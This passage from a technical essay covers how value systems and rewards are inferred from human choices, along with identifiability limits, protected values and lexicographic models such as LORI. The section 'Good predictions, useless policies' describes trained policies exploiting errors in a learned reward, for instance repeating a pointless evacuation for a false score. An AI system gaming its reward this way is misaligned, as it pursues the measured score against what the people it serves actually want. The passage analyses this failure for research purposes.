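SVSL-P had the highest representativeness in both domains and came close to the true number of value systems in Firefighters. It also had the most coherent grounding, although in the car domain its lead over PbMORL was clear only for safety and comfort. In that domain, it reproduced only 75% of the judgements about comfort, so the weights on comfort apply to a rather inaccurate measure of it.

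### Good predictions, useless policies

SVSL reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' test choices, yet its policies had a hypervolume of zero.

Hypervolume measures how good a set of policies is when there are several values. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its average totals on each value. With two values, each policy covers the rectangle between a fixed reference point and its own point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. With three values it is a volume. Suppose the reference point is (0, 0), as it was in Firefighters, and one policy scores 7 for professionalism and 4 for proximity while another scores 5 for both. The first covers 7 × 4 = 28. The second adds a 5 × 1 strip that the first doesn't cover, for a total of 33.

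A policy adds to the hypervolume only if it scores above zero on both values, so a hypervolume of zero means that every policy SVSL produced, in all ten runs, scored zero or less on at least one. SVSL's clusters also did badly on maximum utility loss, which is the largest gap, over all sets of weights, between the best achievable score and the score of the best learned policy. The loss was about 47 points, in a domain where good policies total between 4 and 8 on each value and runs last at most 50 steps. A gap that large requires losing nearly 1 point on most steps, which is the penalty for a pointless action or an incapacitated firefighter.

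A reward function that ranks nine out of ten pairs correctly can still lead to this because the comparisons test it only on the kinds of trajectories in the data, of which 80% came from near-optimal policies and the rest from random behaviour. Policy training searches all possible trajectories for the highest reward, so it tends to find the network's mistakes. Suppose the network gives 0.2 instead of −1 for evacuating an empty building. In a recorded run where this happens once, an error of 1.2 rarely changes which run ranks higher. But a policy could repeat the action 50 times for a learned total of 10, more than any good rescue earns, while its true total would be −50.

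SVSL-P corrects such errors by collecting preferences about the trajectories its own policies produce. As soon as a policy starts evacuating empty buildings, the simulated firefighters rank this below a rescue, and the reward for it falls. In Firefighters, the maximum utility loss across its clusters was only 0.17.

The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, however, because SVSL-P also received far more data. SVSL had 100 overall comparisons from each firefighter. With the settings in the supplement, SVSL-P asks 11 firefighters about 300 pairs every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That is 1.3 million judgements, or 88,000 per firefighter, and each covers both values as well as the overall preference. SVSL might have done much better with as many fixed comparisons.

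Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real applications would need fewer questions. They describe the feedback their method needs as less demanding than PbMORL's. This is true of each question, because people answer only for themselves, while PbMORL needs someone to judge the same trajectories under many different sets of weights.

The clusters also had some problems. Different value systems sometimes led to the same policy. In Firefighters, only 47% of the clusters' policies were exactly optimal for some set of weights, although the rest came close, and the two most similar clusters disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons. This may be due more to the domain than to the method, because firefighters with different weights often want the same thing.

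### When groups disagree about meanings

These methods allow groups to differ in their priorities but assume that they all share the same grounding. That assumption may be wrong in a divided society. The two uHelp communities, for example, disagreed about what fairness is.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume only a "near-consensus", in which individuals may have their own groundings as long as some shared grounding matches them closely enough. Needing to compare people's weights is a good reason to want a shared grounding, but it isn't evidence that one exists. In the train study, they concede that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies and leave groundings for individual agents to future work.

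Coherence is a partial check, because a society without a shared grounding should have low coherence. But coherence is an average, so it can hide a minority who understand a value differently. Suppose 90 of 100 people in a neighbourhood app understand fairness as give and take, 10 understand it as equal work, and the two meanings conflict on half of all comparisons. A grounding based on give and take would match the majority perfectly and the minority half the time, for a coherence of 0.95. SVSL-P scored about the same in Firefighters, where everyone shared one grounding and the errors came from imperfect learning. Reporting coherence separately for each person would distinguish a minority with a different grounding from imperfect learning of a shared one.

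The clustering could make the mistake harder to see. Like Berta, members of the minority would seem to care less about fairness than they do, and the program would probably put them in a cluster that gives it a low weight.

Neither study could have detected this, because the researchers' rules defined the values for everyone in the train study, and every agent had the same true rewards in the simulations. A proper test would need to record how each of a group of real people judges the same options on each value. If their judgements fell into distinct groups, the program could learn a grounding for each group, but the weights would be comparable only within a group.

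## When do several value systems explain the same choices?

A low weight on fairness can mean that someone cares little about fairness or that she defines it differently, as with the minority in the neighbourhood app. More generally, several value systems may fit all the data a program has on an agent. Collecting more choices removes some of this ambiguity, but some would remain even with unlimited data.

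### Too few choices

The driver in the two-route example takes the highway if 0.8 − 1.1w is positive, where w is her weight on efficiency. A program that observes her take it once, and assumes she always picks her higher-scoring route, can infer only that w is below 0.727. Weights of 0.1 and 0.7 both fit, so her choice doesn't reveal which value matters more to her.

Each further choice adds an inequality. If an agent with m values prefers option a to option b, then

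w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ ≥ 0,

where dᵢ is how much better a scores than b on value i. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form an interval if there are two values and a polygon if there are three.

Demonstrations restrict the weights in the same way. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

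(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π holds the corresponding probabilities under the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula compares where the policy's action leads with where action a leads, assuming the agent follows the policy afterwards. It is linear in R, so if R is a weighted sum of known value rewards, each line of the formula is a linear inequality in the weights.

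The interval or polygon may never shrink to a point. A city has a finite number of sensible routes, so a driver who always takes the best one changes her route only when her weights cross certain values. All the weights between two consecutive values lead to the same drives.

### The units of each value

If the two routes' efficiency scores were ten times as large, at −18 and −21, the highway would lose 3 on efficiency and still gain 0.8 on sustainability. Taking it would then imply an efficiency weight below 0.8/3.8, or 0.21, instead of below 0.727.

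A program that learns the grounding from yes-or-no judgements cannot choose between these units. The city route remains more efficient than the highway if the program multiplies all the efficiency scores by any positive number. Using the same multiplier for every value would be harmless, but yes-or-no labels allow a different one for each value. An agent's overall choices depend only on the product of each value's weight and its multiplier, so the program could predict every choice correctly and still report almost any weights. The heavy weight on comfort in the Swiss train study came from yes-or-no labels, so its size may partly reflect the scale of the network's comfort scores.

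If judges sometimes make mistakes, how often they choose each option does give information about scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 57–43 split implies a smaller difference than a 90–10 split. But the scale then depends on how careful the judges are. If they were twice as sensitive to differences in travel time as in fuel use, the learned efficiency scores would be twice as large relative to the sustainability scores. The original driver's weight on efficiency would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 because the judges are better at comparing travel times than fuel use.

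### Values that rise and fall together

In Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated ten drivers with different weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights reproduced every driver's routes, with an error in visit counts of exactly zero in all repetitions, but some of the weights were wrong. The table shows the three drivers who give comfort a weight of one third. Weights and alignments are in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

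| True weights | Learned weights | Average alignment of the driver's routes | Agreement on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 95.0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | −6.77, −9.06, −4.81 | 97.8% |

The first driver doesn't care about fuel, and the second cares about it as much as anything else. For each value, the two drivers' routes have the same average alignment to two decimal places.

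The explanation is that sustainability and efficiency are correlated. Suppose the fuel and time rewards were identical on every road. A driver's score for a route would then be

(weight on sustainability + weight on efficiency) × time reward + weight on comfort × comfort reward.

If the first two rewards were identical, only the sum of their weights would affect a driver's choices, and that sum is 0.67 for all three drivers. In Roadworld the two rewards are similar enough that moving weight from one to the other rarely changes the best route. As a result, the learned comfort weights are within 0.08 of their true values, but the first driver's learned efficiency weight is off by 0.22.

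Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the correlation to fast roads that also save fuel, such as primary roads compared with residential ones. This explains only part of the correlation. Tertiary roads require the least fuel but are fairly slow, and across the six road types the correlation between fuel and time per unit of length is only about 0.3. Segment length probably matters too, because longer segments take more time and fuel.

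The learning algorithm stops changing the weights once the predicted routes match the observed ones, even if the weights are wrong. The published weights are averages over ten runs, each of which could have stopped at different weights. Because weights can't be negative, any error in a weight whose true value is 0 must be positive. The average therefore tends to be above 0 even for values a driver doesn't have, as with the first driver's 0.148 for sustainability.

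The learned weights were wrong for this driver on 5% of random pairs. These pairs include routes that she would never take, so her drives contain little information about those routes.

In Firefighters, by contrast, the same algorithm recovered the weights to three decimal places when given the true grounding. The simulated firefighters chose with some randomness, so any change in their weights slightly changed how often they took each action. The Roadworld drivers always took the best route, so small changes in their weights did not change their routes. Randomness makes weights easier to recover, provided that the algorithm models it correctly.

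### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

If the grounding is given, only the weights are uncertain. Learning a whole reward function, such as the reward for a single value, from behaviour involves further ambiguities. Amin and Singh point out that adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what an agent does. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

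Rescaling rewards and adding a constant to them can both matter for value systems. Rescaling the rewards for only one value changes the weights, as the example with efficiency scores shows. Adding a constant is harmless in Amin and Singh's model because the agent never stops collecting rewards. But a road trip ends, so subtracting 1 from the reward for every road segment would penalise a route with 14 segments by 4 more than a route with 10.

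A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If γ is 1, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel out, and the total for a trajectory changes only by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. For example, the new reward could include a bonus of 5 for driving onto a bridge and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. Every route across the bridge would keep its old total.

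*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows in general that if agents choose with the kind of randomness that maximum-entropy IRL assumes, their behaviour determines the reward function only up to such a potential, even when the transitions and discount factor are known. A program that learned sustainability from recordings of very sustainable drivers could therefore rate driving onto the bridge as good for the environment.

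Value weights over a known grounding mostly avoid this problem, because two sets of weights rarely produce rewards that differ by exactly a potential. One exception is a value like progress, if a program measures it as the reduction in straight-line distance to the destination. Every complete route from home to work then makes the same total progress, so a driver who always takes the best route would drive the same way whether progress had a weight of 0 or 0.9. Similarly, we can't learn how much a driver cares about safety from choices among equally safe routes.

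### Unknown rationality

So far, we have assumed that the program is given the rule agents use to turn their priorities into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Even from perfect observations of the person's behaviour π, the program can infer only that p(R) = π.

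Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because the planner could produce π regardless of the reward. The table lists some explanations for a driver's choice to take the highway.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her actual mix of efficiency and sustainability | With ordinary human biases |
| Nothing | She would drive this way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does at each junction | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
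| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each junction | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of her actual priorities | The reverse of her ordinary planning |

Watching the driver in more cities wouldn't help, because each explanation would also fit whatever she does there. A program that acted on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues which shows that, for any policy the program follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. The driver's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

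One might reply that most of these explanations are contrived and that the program should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward function (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then argue as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that explain π can generate π with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function.
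2. A few further instructions turn π into the second, third or fourth explanation in the table.
3. Each of these three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation of all.
4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes two minus signs, so the fifth explanation is about as long as the first.

The argument holds in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. It doesn't prove that the true explanation is longer than the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, and support it by noting how much detail an account of human biases needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree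 about what counts as irrational, so the description would depend on whose judgement it followed.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If people pursue goals in biased ways, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may represent both their goals and their biases, even if describing the biases takes a lot of information.

Even then, the reversed explanation would be only slightly longer. A program that strictly favoured shorter explanations would give the original odds of about 1,000 to 1 if the two minus signs added ten bits. But those odds depend on the programming language, and no evidence could change them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, makes this point about theories with identical predictions and adds that being unable to tell them apart is harmless if only prediction matters. But *preferences as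 an instinctive stance* argues that the purpose of ascribing preferences to people is to satisfy them. If so, the choice of explanation matters, because a program that served the reverse of the driver's priorities would work against her, however well it predicted her routes.

Researchers who study value systems exclude the contrived explanations by supplying the grounding, forbidding negative weights and assuming that agents try to promote their values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't justify them, and they hope that a few will be enough for a program to infer the rest from data. These assumptions seem reasonable, but ordinary mistakes can still distort the weights.

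Suppose a driver gives efficiency a weight of 0.65 and believes that every delay is twice as long as it is. The highway is the better route for her by 0.8 − 1.1 × 0.65, or 0.085. But she thinks it loses 0.6 on efficiency instead of 0.3, so it looks worse than the city route by 0.11, and she takes the city route. The program concludes that her weight is above 0.727. If she doubles every delay, her choices in every city will match those of an accurate driver with a weight of 0.79. Her bias has the same effect as a change of units, so the program cannot detect it from recorded trips, however many there are. Asking her how long she expects the highway to take would help, but only if the program assumes that she reports her beliefs accurately.

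### When the ambiguity matters

It is often unnecessary to find a unique reward function, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what someone wants to know or do with the result. The ambiguity is harmless if

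f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′).

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the ambiguity left by the data as a set of transformations, such as rescaling and potential shaping. Two reward functions are indistinguishable from the data if and only if one of these transformations turns the first into the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use this description in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to compare data sources and uses of the learned reward, which can help researchers choose data that suit their purpose.

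On the existing roads, the learned weights correctly predict the first Roadworld driver's routes from every starting point, so the ambiguity is harmless. The predictions can go wrong when new options appear. Suppose the city opens a road that scores 1 higher than the old road on sustainability, 0.2 lower on efficiency and the same on comfort. The learned weights score the new road 0.06 higher overall, but the driver, who doesn't care about fuel, would score it 0.13 lower.

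Ambiguity also matters when someone uses the weights to describe what a person cares about. A report that this driver gives sustainability a weight of 15% would be false even if she never faced a choice of routes that revealed the error. This is a serious limitation because the reason for learning separate values is to explain choices.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows how the layout of an environment affects what a program can learn. Its example uses two simulated grids with the same features in different arrangements. Even unlimited feedback in the second grid leaves a larger set of possible rewards than feedback in the first. A reward learned only in the second grid may therefore fail in the first, while one learned in the first works in both. Feedback can only reveal preferences about the feature differences that the available trajectories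 produce. If every route that saves a minute also saves the same amount of fuel, no feedback about those routes can separate the value placed on time from the value placed on fuel.

### Changing the environment

One way to tell the value systems apart is to watch the same agent in a different environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y on the way may be rewarding too. By moving the walls, an experimenter can find out that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

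If the experimenter can change the environment at will, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The method first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Each choice halves the range of possible values for the α at which the agent is indifferent between the two options. If that α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

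Amin and Singh also tested mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 single mazes with various settings of a standard IRL method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average. They report that choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective.

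City planners can compare a driver's routes before and after a bridge closes, since they can't rebuild a road network to study her. The comparison works only if her priorities stay the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing a maximum-entropy agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant. This is because a potential cancels out only for particular transitions and a particular discount factor. Suppose drivers can now end their trip at either of two viewpoints, one of which is on the bridge. Those who stop on the bridge receive the false bonus of 5 without incurring the penalty for leaving, so the program overestimates how many drivers will stop there and can correct its reward. The result also fixes the scale of the reward, but only because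 the model specifies how random the agent is.

Recording more drivers helps if they share a value system, because members of one cluster who live in different parts of a city are like one driver in several environments. But if the program clusters people with different priorities together, combining their choices would make the weights look more certain than they are.

### Questions that separate the values

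Graded answers about her two trips would determine both of the driver's weights, because they replace inequalities with equations. But when the values are closely correlated, small errors in her answers can cause large errors in the weights. Suppose the options in one comparison differ by 1.0 on efficiency and 0.9 on sustainability, and those in another by 0.9 and 1.0. A driver with weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability should answer 2.9 and 2.8. If she answers 3.0 and 2.7, the program calculates weights of 3 and 0, as if she didn't care about sustainability. If the options had differed by 1.0 on efficiency alone in the first comparison and on sustainability alone in the second, the same errors would have given weights of 2.1 and 0.9.

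It therefore helps to find choices where correlated values favor different options. In Roadworld, a tertiary road uses 7 units of fuel and 50 of time per unit of length, while an unclassified road uses 20 of fuel and 25 of time and is more comfortable. A driver who cares only about comfort and efficiency would always choose the unclassified road over a tertiary road of the same length, so anyone who chooses the tertiary road must give sustainability some weight. A survey could ask about this choice even if no real trip offers it, though people may find it harder to answer questions about trips they never make.

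### Reporting a range of weights

When the data leave several value systems possible, a program can report all of them. To predict a new choice, it calculates the smallest and largest score differences that the remaining weights allow. After the driver takes the highway once, her weight on efficiency could be anything from 0 to 0.727. If another route loses 0.1 on efficiency and gains 0.5 on sustainability, its advantage is between 0.06 and 0.5, so she should take it whatever her exact weight is. On her second trip, the highway's advantage is between −0.23 and 0.5, so the program should ask her.

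A probability distribution contains more detail, but some of that detail comes from the starting belief. If all weights were equally likely at first, the driver's choice of the highway implies a 69% probability that sustainability matters more to her than efficiency. If the starting belief favoured high efficiency weights, with a probability density of 2w, the same choice would imply 47%. Anyone who publishes such a probability should therefore also publish the starting belief.

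The first Roadworld driver's routes support a comfort weight of roughly one third to two fifths, but they don't determine how the rest divides between sustainability and efficiency. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report only average weights for Roadworld, not the spread across the ten runs. Even that spread could understate the uncertainty, because ten runs may not find every set of weights that fits the routes.

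## What if a person refuses to trade one value for another?

In a weighted sum with positive weights, a large enough gain on one value always makes up for a loss on another. Some people reject such trades for certain values. They may say that no amount of money could justify cutting down an old forest, or that they would never take a more dangerous road to save time.

### Lexicographic priority

The usual model of such a person is a lexicographic order, which ranks options the way a dictionary sorts words. She compares two options on her most important value and picks the one that scores higher. If they tie, she compares them on the second value, and so on. Formally, she prefers a to b if a scores higher on some value i, so that Aᵢ(a) > Aᵢ(b), and the two options score equally on every value she ranks above i.

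Suppose a driver puts safety first and efficiency second, and has three roads to choose from.

| Road | Safety | Efficiency | Score with weights 0.5, 0.5 | Score with weights 0.95, 0.05 | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | −1.00 | −2.50 | −1.750 | −1.075 | 1 |
| Coast | −1.00 | −3.00 | −2.000 | −1.100 | 2 |
| Tunnel | −1.10 | −1.50 | −1.300 | −1.120 | 3 |

With equal weights, the tunnel comes first because it is much faster and only slightly more dangerous, but the driver ranks it last no matter how much faster it is. Economists call this non-compensation, and *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions* (2025) traces it to work by Fishburn in 1975. Under non-compensation, only the order of the scores on each value matters, so the units of the grounding don't matter and yes-or-no judgements about each value are enough to learn the grounding.

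Very unequal weights can imitate her ranking, as the scores with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 show. Here, the safety weight has to be above 0.9375. But suppose a bridge opens that scores −1.01 on safety and −0.50 on efficiency. The driver ranks it below the valley and coast roads, but weights of 0.95 and 0.05 put it first. Imitating her now takes a safety weight above 0.996. In general, weights reproduce her ranking if the ratio of the safety weight to the efficiency weight exceeds D/d, where D is the largest difference in efficiency among the options and d is the smallest non-zero difference in safety. The safety weight can't be exactly 1, because the valley and coast roads would then tie.

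When safety can take any value in a range, d has no minimum and no weights work. No other real-valued score works either, a result that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose such a score existed. At each level of safety, take one fast road and one slow road. The fast road must score higher, so there is a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because every road at a safer level beats every road at a less safe one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every level of safety, which is impossible because a range of real numbers contains more numbers than there are fractions.

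A value system can be a complete and consistent ranking that no scoring formula represents exactly. Real measurements have limited precision, so in practice this is a smaller problem than the extreme weights a formula needs to approximate such a ranking. For a driver who never trades safety for time, weights of 0.996 for safety and 0.004 for time would suggest that she hardly cares about time, even though she always takes the faster of two equally safe roads.

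### Options that no weights select

Weighted sums also fail for some people who have no absolute priorities. An option is Pareto-efficient if no alternative is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Every such option is a reasonable choice for someone, but some of them don't get the highest weighted sum under any set of weights.

In the two-route example, the city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Suppose a third route, a suburban road, scores −2.0 and −1.7. It is faster than the highway and burns less fuel than the city route, so it is Pareto-efficient. It outscores the city route only if the weight on efficiency is below 0.6, and the highway only if that weight is above 0.83. No weight meets both conditions. On a graph with one axis for each value, the suburban road lies below the straight line between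 the other two.

A commuter might still take the suburban road every day. If she has to be at work on time and −2.0 is just fast enough, the highway is too slow for her, and the suburban road burns the least fuel of the routes that get her there on time. Her preferences form a lexicographic order with a capped first value, so all punctual routes tie on that value and she chooses among them by fuel.

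Maximum-entropy IRL with a sensitivity of 1, fitted to her drives, would give efficiency an oddly high weight of 0.89, as if she cared about little except speed. It would predict that she takes the suburban road on 32% of days and the city route on 37%. If the program could also learn the sensitivity, the best fit would be zero, which would describe her as picking her route at random.

### Protected values

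Psychologists have studied refusals to trade since the 1990s. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca define protected values as those that people resist trading off against other values, particularly economic values. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments in which people responded to proposals to put a price on sacred values with moral outrage and "cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own moral standing.

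These refusals could reflect absolute priorities, or they could overstate very strong ones. Baron and Leshner (2000) tested this in seven experiments in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*. In the first, 50 students heard a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and said whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, they called 57% of the actions unacceptable whatever the benefits. The rate ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins to 90% for dumping factory waste in a river. An interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They thought of some about half the time, but changed only 10% of their refusals.

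In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants had to look for exceptions to half of their answers. The share of refusals fell from 48% to 34% for those items but barely changed for the items they hadn't reconsidered (46% before, 47% after). Thinking of one exception evidently didn't make people doubt their other refusals.

The clearest evidence against absolute priorities involves risk. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were regulators deciding whether to let farmers grow a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the benefits from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a person as having a protected value in a given case if she said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how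 often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Probability of harm | Cases without a protected value | Cases with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who would accept no harm for any benefit should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above zero. Yet people with protected values approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the risk was tiny. People might treat very small probabilities as zero, so in another experiment Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from 1 occurrence to 125. Larger amounts reduced approval about as much for protected values as for others, which is hard to explain if people find any amount equally unacceptable.

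People can also have several protected values at once, although two values can't both come first in a lexicographic order. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine having to cut one of two government programmes, and 32 of them gave answers that allowed a comparison between protected and unprotected programmes. When both programmes were protected, these 32 people didn't consider it immoral to cut either of them in about two-thirds of cases. But they were more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided when the programmes were protected than when they weren't (23% against 12%). Some people may therefore refuse trade-offs because they believe conflicts won't arise. If a learning program never observes the conflict, it has no evidence about how the person would resolve it.

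Tetlock's 2003 review of this research, *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a forbidden trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic. However, Tanner and Medin found in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* that people with strong protected values were unaffected by whether a problem described its outcomes positively or negatively, while people with few protected values were strongly affected. Answers that stay the same when the wording changes suggest a real priority.

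Many of these refusals seem to mean that the person would trade only for a very large gain, and a smaller number may be absolute. Most refusals in the first experiment survived the challenge, and some of those that didn't may have given way to pressure from the interviewer. The participants were mostly students and paid volunteers judging imaginary cases. One refusal in a survey isn't enough evidence for a program that learns value systems to give a value absolute priority. The program should also ask about small risks and small amounts.

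### Rules about actions

A lexicographic order may be the wrong model even for people whose refusals are sincere. Baron and Spranca suggest that protected values are rules about what one may do, whatever the consequences. In one question from Baron and Leshner's study, opening a dam for a month each year would save 20 species of fish but wipe out 2 others downstream. Somebody who ranks the survival of species above everything else should open the dam, because losing 2 species is better than losing 20. But people with protected values were more reluctant than others to cause a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias*, found the same link in three experiments.

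These people seem to follow a rule closer to "do not destroy a species" than to "as few species as possible should die out". A grounding can express this rule if it scores actions as well as their results, as the value rewards in a Markov value decision process can. The program would then need "not causing extinctions" as a separate value from "preventing extinctions". Which matters more may depend on the group and the problem, since Tanner and Medin found that protected values were more often associated with a felt duty to act than with a ban on acting.

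The theory also predicts that people with protected values care less about quantity, so destroying a large forest seems no worse to them than destroying a small one. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* tested this with two methods and reproduced the earlier finding of indifference with one of them. The apparent indifference may therefore depend partly on how researchers measure preferences.

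A model with weights can represent reluctance by subtracting a fixed penalty from any option that exchanges a protected value for money. Choice modellers call this taboo trade-off aversion. Suppose someone has a weight of 3 on forests and 1 on money, with a penalty of 2. She would want more than 2.3 units of money for losing 0.1 units of forest, and more than 5 for losing a whole unit. The loss is ten times as large, but the price only about doubles, so she looks insensitive to quantity. The penalty adds only one parameter to the logistic regression for pairwise choices. However, somebody has to decide which exchanges count as taboo, and a large enough gain still overcomes the penalty.

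### Learning a lexicographic order from choices

A strict lexicographic order is too fragile to fit to real choices, because one mistake on the first value would contradict it. It also forces people to care about negligible differences. The driver above would give up any amount of time for a safety gain of 0.0001. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, solve both problems with a method called LORI, which allows for errors and gives each value a tolerance threshold ε. For value i, the probability that a person sees option a as significantly better than b is

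Pᵢ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b) − εᵢ))),

where rᵢ is the reward function for that value and αᵢ is the person's sensitivity. This probability is above one half only if a's advantage exceeds the threshold. The probability of seeing no significant difference, Pᵢ(same), is whatever remains after subtracting Pᵢ(a) and Pᵢ(b) from 1. With two values, the person chooses a with probability

P(a) = P₁(a) + P₁(same) × P₂(a).

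The second value counts only to the extent that the first does not decide the choice. Each additional value adds a term to the sum in the same way.

Hüyük and colleagues gave their simulated experts thresholds of 0.1 and a sensitivity of about 22. With these settings, for example, if one road is safer by 0.05 and slower by 0.3, a driver who puts safety first picks the safer road with probability 0.25 and the faster one with probability 0.74. (In the remaining 1% of cases she sees no difference on either value.) If the first road is safer by 0.2, she picks it with probability 0.90. She then picks the other road with probability at most 0.10, however fast it is, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough time saving would make her almost certain to pick it.

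To fit the model, the program multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices and uses gradient descent to adjust the reward functions and thresholds until this product, the likelihood, is as high as possible. It doesn't need the order of the values beforehand, because it learns which reward function works best when ranked first. However, it doesn't label the learned functions with the values they represent. If a grounding were already available, a program could instead fit one model for each possible order of the values and keep the best, which would take only six models for three values.

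Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on a simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts wanted to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or more, and only then to shrink the tumour. Trained on 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI predicted new ones with 92.4% accuracy, against 89.1% for T-REX, a similar method with a single reward function. The difference is small, and LORI's results varied by 2.7 points across five repetitions.

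The treatment plans based on the two models differed more. Judged by the experts' true preferences, the best possible plan beat the T-REX plan 82% of the time but beat the LORI plan only 62% of the time (with a spread of 16 points). A single reward can predict most choices and still produce a worse plan, because it lets a smaller tumour make up for a dangerously low cell count.

### What a weighted sum shows about liver transplants

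The second test used real decisions about who received a donated liver in the United States in 2019. The data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons between a patient who received an organ and another who could have received it. Hüyük and colleagues described each patient by benefit (how many days of life the transplant would add) and need (how soon the patient would die without one).

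T-REX learned weights of 0.0086 on benefit and 0.0137 on need. These weights make one day of need worth 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any difference in need. LORI learned an ordering in which need came first and benefit mattered mainly when two patients' needs differed by less than about 65 days. Hüyük and colleagues report that when needs differed by more than that, no difference in benefit could change the outcome. LORI's result fits the official procedure better, since hospitals receive offers for their sickest patients first and clinicians then decide whether to accept the organ or wait for a better one.

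The learned priority is less strict than this description suggests. Hüyük and colleagues write that a difference of more than 65 days guarantees the organ to the needier patient, but their formula gives that patient only about a 50% chance at 65 days. At 100 days, the chance is only about 60% if the other patient would live years longer with the organ. The data also reflect an institution's rules, so they don't show that any individual doctor has lexicographic values.

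### Thresholds can produce cycles

Tolerance thresholds make the model more realistic, but they can prevent it from ranking the options. Suppose a driver ignores safety differences below 0.1 and chooses among three roads.

| Road | Safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1.06 | −1.0 |
| Y | −1.00 | −2.0 |
| Z | −0.94 | −3.0 |

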